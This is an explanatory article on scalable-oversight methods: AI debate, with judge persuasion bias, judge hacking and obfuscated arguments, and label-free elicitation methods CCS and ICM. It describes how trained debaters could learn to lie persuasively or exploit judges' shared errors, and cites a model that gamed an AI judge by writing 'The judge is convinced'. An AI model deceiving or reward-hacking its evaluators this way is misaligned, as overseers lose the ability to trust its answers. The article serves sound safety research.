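# Persuaded judges and salient features: how AI debate and judge-free elicitation go wrong, and which error grows with model capability

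## How debate and judge-free elicitation look for the truth, and how each can err

Debate and unsupervised elicitation are two families of methods for getting true answers from AI systems whose work people cannot check. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Unsupervised elicitation looks for answers, or patterns inside the model, that fit together the way true statements must, without using a judge or an answer key.

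Debate and judge-free elicitation both respond to a weakness in the usual ways of training language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human writing picks up human misconceptions. A model trained on human ratings produces whatever raters score highly, including mistakes the raters can't see. Making the model bigger probably won't help, because the problem is what the training rewards.

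AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI calls the general problem of rewarding good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge "scalable oversight". The hope is that the model has information its supervisors lack. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call that information the model's "knowledge" as a shorthand. Neither method has to settle the dispute over whether a language model believes anything in the ordinary sense.

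### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in its basic form:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its chance of winning.

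The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." "AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point, and has to follow only the line of argument the debaters chose to contest, not every consideration relevant to a holiday.

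Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory and leave it to experiment whether it holds for human judges. After training, a user can take the opening answer from step 2 without running the debate. The verdicts are the signal that trains the debaters, so a regular mistake in them ends up in the model.

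In this design, the debaters choose their own answers and don't have to lie. Researchers who want to know whether a liar can fool the judge usually assign the sides instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, each debater must defend one of two opposing statements for three rounds without conceding, and is prompted to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric".

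Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran the game mostly with people in every role (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). The debaters had read a science-fiction story, the judge had not, and they argued over a comprehension question with one right and one wrong answer. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted verbatim from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and on every later turn, and chose when to stop. A debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. Moving the judge from 50% to 80% raised the score from −1 to about −0.32, whether the debater was honest or lying. The judge's score was log₂ of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round, which rewarded both accuracy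 and speed.

A success rate for debate needs a baseline for comparison. One baseline is the judge answering alone, which in the story experiment is close to chance. Before any argument, judges put their probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, because people can't guess the plot of a story they haven't read. The other baseline is consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who defends one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character allowance so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common training method in which a model learns to produce what human raters prefer, because there too the rater hears one persuasive source that nobody contradicts. If debate beats the lone judge, the gain might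 come entirely from the quotations. If it also beats consultancy, the opponent probably accounts for some of the gain.

### A popular falsehood in front of a judge

A judge may already have a view on a question, such as whether eating sugar makes children hyperactive. Controlled trials in which the families did not know who had eaten sugar have generally found no such effect, but many parents would say there is one. A judge who shares their view would do worse than a coin toss when answering alone.

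In an imagined debate, the debater for "yes" describes a birthday party that every parent will recognise, adds that sugar passes quickly into the blood and that the brain runs on it, and sounds sure throughout. The debater for "no" reports the trials, explains why it matters that the families didn't know, and concedes that some of the trials were small. The "yes" debater answers that a laboratory is nothing like a party. The "no" debater replies honestly that parties are exciting with or without cake, and that parents who expect wild behaviour tend to see it. This is a good reply, but it comes at the end of a dense paragraph, so the judge gives it little weight and decides for "yes".

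Judge persuasion bias is systematic error in verdicts that comes from the presentation of an argument, whatever its correctness. One lost debate does not establish it. A proper test moves the presentation and checks whether the verdict follows: give the warm, confident prose to the debater for "no", the dense paragraph to the debater for "yes", and keep the evidence as it was. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built an experiment on this idea. They added a rhetorical device, such as jargon or extra length, to the argument for the right answer in some debates and to the argument for the wrong answer in others. Their measure of the bias amounts to

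½ × [P(judge picks A, device on A's side) − P(judge picks A, device on B's side)]

and it came to 8.6 percentage points. That figure describes debates that Liu and colleagues had selected for their power to sway at least one AI judge, so it is no estimate of what an ordinary debate would show.

If the judge in the sugar debate still said "yes" after the swap, the cause would be the judge's prior belief. Irving and colleagues discuss this as belief bias, the tendency to weigh an argument by how well it fits one's prior beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. Prior belief and smooth delivery can both sway a judge toward the same answer, and training on verdicts gives a debater no incentive to separate them. If bringing up the birthday party wins the debate, training reinforces that tactic.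 Learning to exploit a judge's systematic errors in this way is called judge hacking.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a property of the text that these numbers track, such as its tone or perhaps its truth. Often a feature corresponds to a direction, which means a particular weighted sum of the activations is high when the text has the property and low when it doesn't. A probe is a small classifier that computes such a sum and turns it into an answer.

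Fitting a probe is routine when a thousand statements are already labelled true or false, but nobody has labels for the questions that matter most here. Burns and colleagues avoid the need for labels by using contrast pairs. They take a yes-no question, append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" copy, and do the same for "No", to remove the difference caused by the words themselves. The two halves of a pair should then differ mainly in that one is true and the other false.

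Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), adjusts a probe until it gives confident and opposite answers to the two halves of each pair. The search uses no labels, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better. Other unsupervised methods work on a model's outputs. For example, internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

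Several features may pass such a test, and which one the search returns depends on salience, meaning how easily the method finds each feature. A feature that explains much of the variation in the activations is salient. Burns and colleagues found encouraging evidence that truth, or something correlated with it, was easy to find in their datasets. The direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most, chosen without regard to consistency, gave 70.1% accuracy on average, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

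The sugar question can go through the same steps in a batch with a thousand others. On most of them, such as whether cats are mammals, the true answer and the popular answer are the same. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, features that represent what various groups believe are useful for predicting internet text, and a feature for "most people would agree with this" flips between the "Yes" copy and the "No" copy just as truth does. If that feature is more salient than truth, the probe settles on it, answers the cat question correctly, and returns a confident "yes" on sugar, even though nobody in the procedure has argued for that answer or lied.

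This is feature-salience bias, the systematic error that occurs when unsupervised elicitation finds a prominent feature other than truth. The sugar case is hypothetical, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, list human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent than truth in real use. Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their experiments that existing methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reports a milder form of the same tendency.

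### Why more debates or more data do not average the errors away

If each reader of the sugar debate independently has a 40% chance of picking the wrong side, a majority vote of 101 readers is wrong only about 2% of the time. If the smoother speaker raises each reader's chance of error to 60%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Voting amplifies the typical judge's tendency to be right or wrong. A bias that raised each reader's chance of error from 20% to 35% would barely affect the vote, so a measured persuasion effect is not enough to show that panels of judges fail. Irving and colleagues list majority voting among their possible remedies, and it makes sense where judges have different weaknesses, but it can't remove a weakness that most of them share.

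Holding new debates, instead of polling more readers of the old one, has the same problem if the debaters keep finding the same winning argument. Ten verdicts that all depend on one mistaken assumption provide little more evidence than one verdict. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, formally distinguishes the two kinds of error. It treats the human judge as an oracle that a larger procedure can consult. Consulting the oracle often enough reveals the right answer if its errors are just noise, but if it is systematically wrong, the procedure has to ask it different questions. The post also raises the possibility that trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that people happen to get wrong, in which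 case a low error rate on ordinary questions would offer little protection.

Irving and colleagues saw something like this on a small scale. Their judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random. When two programs each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With random pixels, the errors were scattered more or less across all the digits, but the successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9, because a 5 passes easily for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest one had no way to show the dark patch that rules out an 8. More rounds of the same game with the same classifier would presumably produce the same lies, though different rules might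 prevent them.

The corresponding hope for probes is that more unlabelled text will correct their errors. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all ten of their datasets together, average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 71.5%. (The average excludes one model that gained much more, because it had already been trained on most of the test datasets.) A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7% on the same activations, so they contained information that CCS missed. Extra data makes the estimate of a direction more precise, but it doesn't help the search select truth over popular belief. Even on questions where the two differ, both are self-consistent, and there are no labels to show which is right.

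### Three senses of "worse with capability"

In the plainest sense, error grows when the method returns a wrong answer on a larger share of questions. More capable debaters could raise or lower this rate, since the liar tells the sugar story more convincingly but the honest opponent also rebuts it better. A probe's error rate depends on whether truth becomes more or less salient relative to competing features as models advance.

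Errors can also become harder to notice even as the error rate falls. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and reviewers catch 15 of the mistakes. Its successor is wrong on only 10, but reviewers catch just one, so the number of missed errors rises from five to nine. Canavan and colleagues worry about this particularly with unsupervised methods. People need those methods most where they have no labels to check against, so a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

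The remaining sense is amplification, where training on a method's answers makes its error grow. Debate carries this risk because the verdict is the reward. A debater can therefore learn to use any regular weakness in the judge, and a more capable one may find more such weaknesses. Probing a finished model does not carry this risk, because finding the popular-belief feature does not strengthen it. Burns and colleagues see an advantage in unsupervised methods because they avoid relying on human evaluators whom a model may be learning to mislead. The risk returns if developers use the probe's answers as a reward in further training, since a probe that had found the popular-belief feature would lead to the model being rewarded for agreeing that sugar makes children hyperactive.

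## Theory: when an honest debater beats a persuasive one

Because the verdict in a debate is also the training reward, debate produces honest models only if honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues give a mathematical argument that it can be. Their argument assumes an ideal judge who can check only small facts but always checks them correctly.

### What debate can do with an ideal judge

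One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to a very large limit. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and in each half of it. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 splits. If Alice's original total was correct, Bob cannot win.

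The example shows why lying might be harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of the false count, while the opponent only has to show that one part is wrong.

The general version of the argument uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It replaces the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions H can settle depend on the help it gets:

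- Working alone, H can answer the class of questions called P.
- With one debater supplying evidence, H can settle any question whose answer has a proof that H can check. This class is NP, and Irving and colleagues compare it to ordinary reinforcement learning, where people rate answers they couldn't have produced.
- With two opposing debaters and enough turns, H can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

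Alice can win on question q if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1. This means she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge H decides in her favor. Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, but it gives them hope that a weak judge need not limit how much a strong model can truthfully report.

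The formula holds for any program H, including one that makes mistakes. Suppose a judge thinks that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) and is right about every other number up to 100. There are 25 primes in that range. A liar can claim there are 26 and, at each split, put the extra one in the part that contains 91. The honest opponent correctly challenges that part each time, which leads the debate to the one number the judge gets wrong. An honest opening of 25 also loses, because the debate again ends at 91. With skilled debaters, the verdict is always wrong, even though the judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers.

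The theory therefore depends heavily on the ideal judge. Irving and colleagues believe that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits the method in practice, but they leave open whether people reach that threshold. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also leaves to future research whether debate worsens only gradually as judges depart from the ideal.

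In the debates Irving and colleagues describe, human judges also have to accept an unfamiliar rule that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. Without this rule, a short exchange couldn't stand in for a large tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may still believe a debater's moving point after the opponent has refuted a weak one.

### When rhetoric cancels out

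Debate can still work when the judge responds to tone as well as evidence. In self-play, the same model argues both sides, so if one debater can learn to sound confident, the other can too. The game is zero-sum, so neither has a reason to leave a useful trick to its opponent. If both sound equally confident, their tone gives neither an advantage, and the judge decides on the evidence. A consultant argues alone, so no opponent offsets the effect of its tone.

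But two equally skilled debaters don't always have equally persuasive things to say. In the sugar debate, the birthday party story helps only the debater for "yes", and a copy of the same model arguing the other side doesn't get an equally vivid story. When debaters choose their own answers, a liar can also pick whichever falsehood sounds best. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to also try to influence the judge's prior beliefs, which helps the honest debater only if those beliefs are easier to weaken than to exploit.

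Debaters can also differ in skill. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the weaker one can't refute, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* predicts that stronger debaters will sometimes win from the weaker position. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reports on a contest in which AI advocates argued before AI judges using evidence from real court cases. The stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the more extreme contests. A stronger model probably finds better points as well as phrasing them better, so these figures reflect the overall difference in skill, not just rhetoric.

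Using the same weights for both debaters removes most of this imbalance, though speaking first or last may still be an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest letting both sides speak at once, or holding each debate twice with the order reversed. They also describe how training could go wrong even between equals. If both debaters become honest, neither practices exposing lies, so one can start lying again and win for a while.

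### Evidence against rhetoric, in numbers

A small model makes the trade-off concrete. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are not measurements. Let P be the chance that the judge picks the true answer, and suppose

log[P / (1 − P)] = e + b(r_T − r_F)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct verdict, which is zero when P is 50%. On the right, e is the force of the evidence as it reaches the judge, b is the judge's bias towards good rhetoric, and r_T and r_F are the rhetorical strength of the true and false sides. With b = 1:

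| Force of evidence (e) | Liar's rhetorical advantage (r_F − r_T) | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 23% |
| 1.6 | 1 | 65% |

When the two sides are equally eloquent, b has no effect, and even a very biased judge does no worse than an unbiased one. The judge is right less than half the time once b times the liar's advantage exceeds e. If the judge is right 69% of the time, a debater that is free to choose its answer earns more reward on average by telling the truth, but at 45% it earns more by lying, and further training will push it to lie.

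The outcome thus depends on whether evidence or one-sided rhetorical advantage grows faster. If a new generation of debaters doubles the force of the evidence from 0.8 to 1.6 while the liar's advantage rises from 0 to 1, accuracy falls from 69% to 65%. If the advantage rises only to 0.5, accuracy increases to 75%. Improving the judge also helps. With e at 0.8 and the liar ahead by 1, halving b raises accuracy from 45% to 57%.

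Liu and colleagues analysed their verdicts with a similar equation, in which a rhetorical device adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the side using it. In an otherwise even debate, their 8.6-point shift would correspond to adding about 0.35 to the log-odds. Both equations probably oversimplify real debates, because the effects of rhetoric and evidence needn't simply add up. Heavy jargon, for example, can hide a good argument, which lowers e itself. Liu and colleagues also point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

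*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) shows how this happens in a review of 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, gave the wrong verdict. Half came from a set of logical reasoning problems, and the judge's own errors in logic caused 11 of those 12 failures. The losing debater had often named the flaw correctly. In terms of the illustration, the honest side had found strong evidence, but little of it reached the judge.

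### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater can also lose because it can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters may know that an argument contains a mistake, but neither can say where.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with an example they credit to Beth Barnes. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The liar claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that some interval must, but can only guess which. After a wrong guess, the liar divides that interval again, and the debate ends at a small range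 that contains no factor. The judge checks it, finds nothing, and awards the win to the liar.

If each of d rounds offers q subclaims and only one in each round leads to the flaw, a debater who guesses will reach it with probability 1/q^d. With ten subclaims and three rounds, that is once in a thousand debates. Training would reward the lie the other 999 times. A better judge would not help, because the judge in this example already makes no mistakes.

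It is hard to say how common the problem is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose without prompting in Barnes's earlier experiments, and they suspect that debates in some settings will tend towards it. The 24 failed debates are stronger evidence of weak judging than of this problem, but they concerned short questions, which give a liar little room to hide a mistake.

One solution is to stop narrowing the debate step by step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can take exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large software change, that would mean explaining in advance why every part of the code works.

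### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the step-by-step narrowing but no longer requires the honest opponent to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the "prover", states an answer, and Bob, the "estimator", gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down in turn.
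4. If Bob's new estimates show that he was wrong in the direction she named, Alice earns a reward in proportion to the error.
5. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can only pick at random, and her pick is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by just 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01, and she earns almost nothing. She could also earn a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the main claim, but he already knows the claim is false.

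Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average winnings close to what her truthful answers earn her. This is the safety half of the result. The other half is that an honest Alice can win, assuming she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If each of those studies has a one in four chance of being overturned, the majority could, in the worst case, be certain to flip, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10. A lower ρ makes training more practical because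 fewer debates are needed for a useful training signal. Over three rounds with ten subclaims each, the number needed is on the order of 4³ = 64 for an argument like the drug example, compared with 1,000 for guessing.

If an honest Alice has only a fragile argument, the protocol rejects it, because the protocol can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. The protocol is therefore a poor fit for long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical steps in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use the protocol for less exact claims.

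The guarantees are weaker in practice than they sound. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable strategy exists but not that training would find it. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the theorem guarantees 90% correct answers only if each assumption fails on at most one question in 12,800, though a real system might well do better than its guarantee. A version dated July 2026 repairs the main theorem by correcting an error in how the earlier preprint defined stability.

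### Judge hacking and juries

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a human judgment, so it has the same problem with the number 91. If the judge believes that 91 is prime, Bob loses the last round for correctly saying that it isn't. The last round also carries the largest reward, because rewards grow each round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem of systematic human error to future protocols.

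*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also stress that a jury must be reliable even in the worst case, on any claim that a debater could steer towards. A debater can do this without a clever argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained against an AI judge without an opponent learned to write lines such as "The judge is convinced".

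A panel of judges is more reliable when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on the same 5% of the questions a debate could end on, voting changes nothing. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.7% of questions, and with seven such judges, on about 0.02%. A liar who can choose the question then has far fewer questions to exploit, but some remain.

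Real judges are rarely independent. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error. For K judges who each err with probability ε, and whose errors have a correlation c, the variance is proportional to

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)c] / K

As K grows, this levels off at ε(1 − ε)c. By this measure, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/c independent judges, or about 3.3 when the correlation c is 0.3. The best models in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* found that discussion made AI panels more accurate only when the panels were diverse.

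Training debaters may increase the correlation between judges' errors. Debaters who have to win over a majority gain most from questions that many judges get wrong together, so a jury that looks diverse on ordinary questions may be much less diverse on the questions skilled debaters pick. Choosing judges whose mistakes don't overlap would help, but as *SLMJury* points out, this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong. Developers can find that out only for questions they already have the answers to.

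## Theory: why consistency alone does not single out truth

Unsupervised elicitation relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, rather than on judges whose mistakes could overlap. This rule is enough to find the truth only if few other features of a model follow it.

### Contrast pairs and normalisation

Consider four claims, two that the political left is likelier to make and two that the right is:

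| | Claim | Truth (1 = true) | Leaning (1 = left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human activity has warmed the climate. | 1 | 1 |
| B | Nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal. | 0 | 1 |
| C | Soviet collectivisation led to famine. | 1 | 0 |
| D | The world has cooled since 1950. | 0 | 0 |

The political labels are crude, but only their pattern matters here. Turning the claims into questions gives four contrast pairs, each with one copy ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". To remove the effect of that last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and do the same for the "No" copies. They call this normalisation.

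Suppose one number in the activations is 1 when a text ends in "Yes" and 0 when it ends in "No". Its average is 1 over the "Yes" copies and 0 over the "No" copies, so subtracting each group's average leaves zero everywhere. A number that tracks truth might be 1, 0, 1, 0 on the "Yes" copies and 0, 1, 0, 1 on the "No" copies. Both averages are ½, so the pattern remains after the subtraction, as ½, −½, ½, −½ on the "Yes" copies and −½, ½, −½, ½ on the "No" copies.

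A number that tracks political leaning is consistent too. The left answers "Yes" to claim A and the right answers "No", so the number flips when the last word changes, and its averages are also ½.

Normalisation can even remove truth. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", the true statements would be exactly those ending in "Yes", so the subtraction would remove both truth and the last word. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, but balancing them exactly requires labels, which nobody would have in real use.

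### The CCS loss

A CCS probe turns each copy's activations into a probability that the copy is true: p⁺ for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ for the "No" copy. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term measures confidence and is zero when the probe is certain that at least one copy is false. Some values show why CCS needs both:

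| Probe's output | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly sure "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| No idea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both copies false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both copies true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A probe could minimize the consistency term alone by assigning 0.5 to every claim, or the confidence term alone by labeling every claim false. The sum of the two terms excludes some features. For instance, whether a claim mentions electricity is the same for both copies, and a probe that gives both copies the same probability can't get its loss on that question below 0.2.

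Political leaning passes the test as well as truth does:

| Claim | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Leaning probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| C | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Average loss** | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct answers** | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Reversing the leaning probe so that the right's claims count as true doesn't help, because it then classifies B and C correctly but A and D incorrectly.

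### Any labelling can reach the best loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds for every way of sorting the questions into two groups. Let h(q) be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, chosen on any basis, even a coin toss. Define a probe by p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answers are exactly h.

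There are 16 ways to label four questions and about 10³⁰¹ ways to label a thousand. All of them tie with truth.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, but Farquhar and colleagues' other theorem shows that even among imperfect probes, the truthful one cannot have a uniquely lowest loss. For any probe and any labelling, we can replace p by 1 − p on both copies wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the labelling. The new probe gives exactly the desired labels and has the same loss.

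The consistency term stays the same because the swap only reverses the sign of the quantity inside the square. The confidence term needs a small change because Burns and colleagues' version rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 for 0.1 and 0.8 would lower the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, even though the new outputs are no more consistent or confident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which gives a loss of 0.02 both before and after the swap. Applying the swap to claims B and C then turns a truth probe into a leaning probe without changing the loss.

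So a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. But the theorems show only that these rival probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues say that a linear probe might not be able to express them, or that training might not find them.

Requiring the probe to be linear does little to single out truth when the batch of questions is small. If the activations contain more numbers than the batch contains texts, and no text's activations are redundant, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling that includes at least one "yes" and one "no". With a very large batch, a linear probe can't reproduce a random labelling, and the main alternatives to truth are other features that the model itself represents along some direction. These could well include political leaning and popular belief.

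It is less clear whether surface patterns are serious rivals to truth. In a post about their results, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of questions that begin with "What" or "Why". The opening word is the same in both copies of a question, so a probe that tracked it directly would have a high loss. The probe would instead have to track the combinations "Why" with "Yes" and "What" with "No". One of the team suggests in the comments that models often store such combinations along a direction of their own, which normalisation leaves in place. Another commenter found this surprising as a general claim, and the team member agreed that it was speculation. If it is wrong, the main risk for CCS is features that flip with the answer anyway, such as somebody's opinion.

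### How salience breaks the tie

Since the loss doesn't distinguish truth from the other solutions, the result depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on one solution when many fit. Salience is a large part of this bias, and the shape of the loss suggests why.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after normalisation the two copies of each question sit at +0.5 and −0.5 along the truth direction, and at +2 and −2 along the leaning direction. A probe that puts a weight of 1 on truth gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, for a loss of about 0.14. The same weight on leaning gives 0.88 and 0.12, for a loss of about 0.014, roughly a tenth as large. A weight of 4 on truth would give that same lower loss, so both directions can still reach the same loss. But training starts from small weights and changes them in small steps, and each step lowers the loss more along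 the leaning direction.

The prompt, the model and the optimiser also affect which probe training finds, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of them leads to truth. They accept that truth could be the most prominent feature. Their proofs remove one reason for trusting CCS, the idea that its loss is specific to knowledge. The remaining evidence is its record on actual datasets.

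Adding more logical rules would exclude some features other than truth, but not all of them. Suppose one person believes claims X and Y, another believes only X, and a third believes only Y. A majority believes X and a majority believes Y, but only one person believes "X and Y". A feature for "most people would agree" can therefore break the rule that if X and Y are each true, "X and Y" is true. A feature for the beliefs of a single coherent person would obey the rules, as would one for the beliefs of any coherent character that a model can imitate. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future methods too.

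Very strict consistency rules might also exclude the feature that the method is looking for. Farquhar and colleagues note in their post that keeping a large set of probabilities fully consistent takes so much computation that even a very capable system probably couldn't do it. A model's knowledge may therefore contain contradictions that a simpler feature doesn't.

### Whether ICM escapes the problem

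ICM uses a different test. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a whole set of labels at once:

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictory pairs

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its proposed label, and P is the probability the model gives that label after seeing all the other labeled examples. The sum is the "mutual predictability" of the labels. The constant α, which Wen and colleagues usually start at 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

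Simple rules forbid contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. These rules are meant to block useless solutions such as giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. They aren't always enough by themselves, since calling every answer to a maths problem false doesn't break any of them.

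Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, usually an unlabelled one with a logical link to those already labelled. The search may also return to an earlier example and correct it.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
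4. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
5. If U has risen, keep the change. If U has fallen by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape from poor early labels. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop in score about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time by the thousandth iteration. The model can then be fine-tuned on the finished labels.

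Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The logical rules leave four of the 16 possible labellings. The two that rate honesty as more harmless than lying but cheating as more harmless than correct code, or the reverse, score lower on mutual predictability. Of the remaining two, the model gives a higher probability to the one that rates honesty and correct code as more harmless. Unlike CCS, ICM can therefore identify which label means "true", because it uses the model's understanding of the words.

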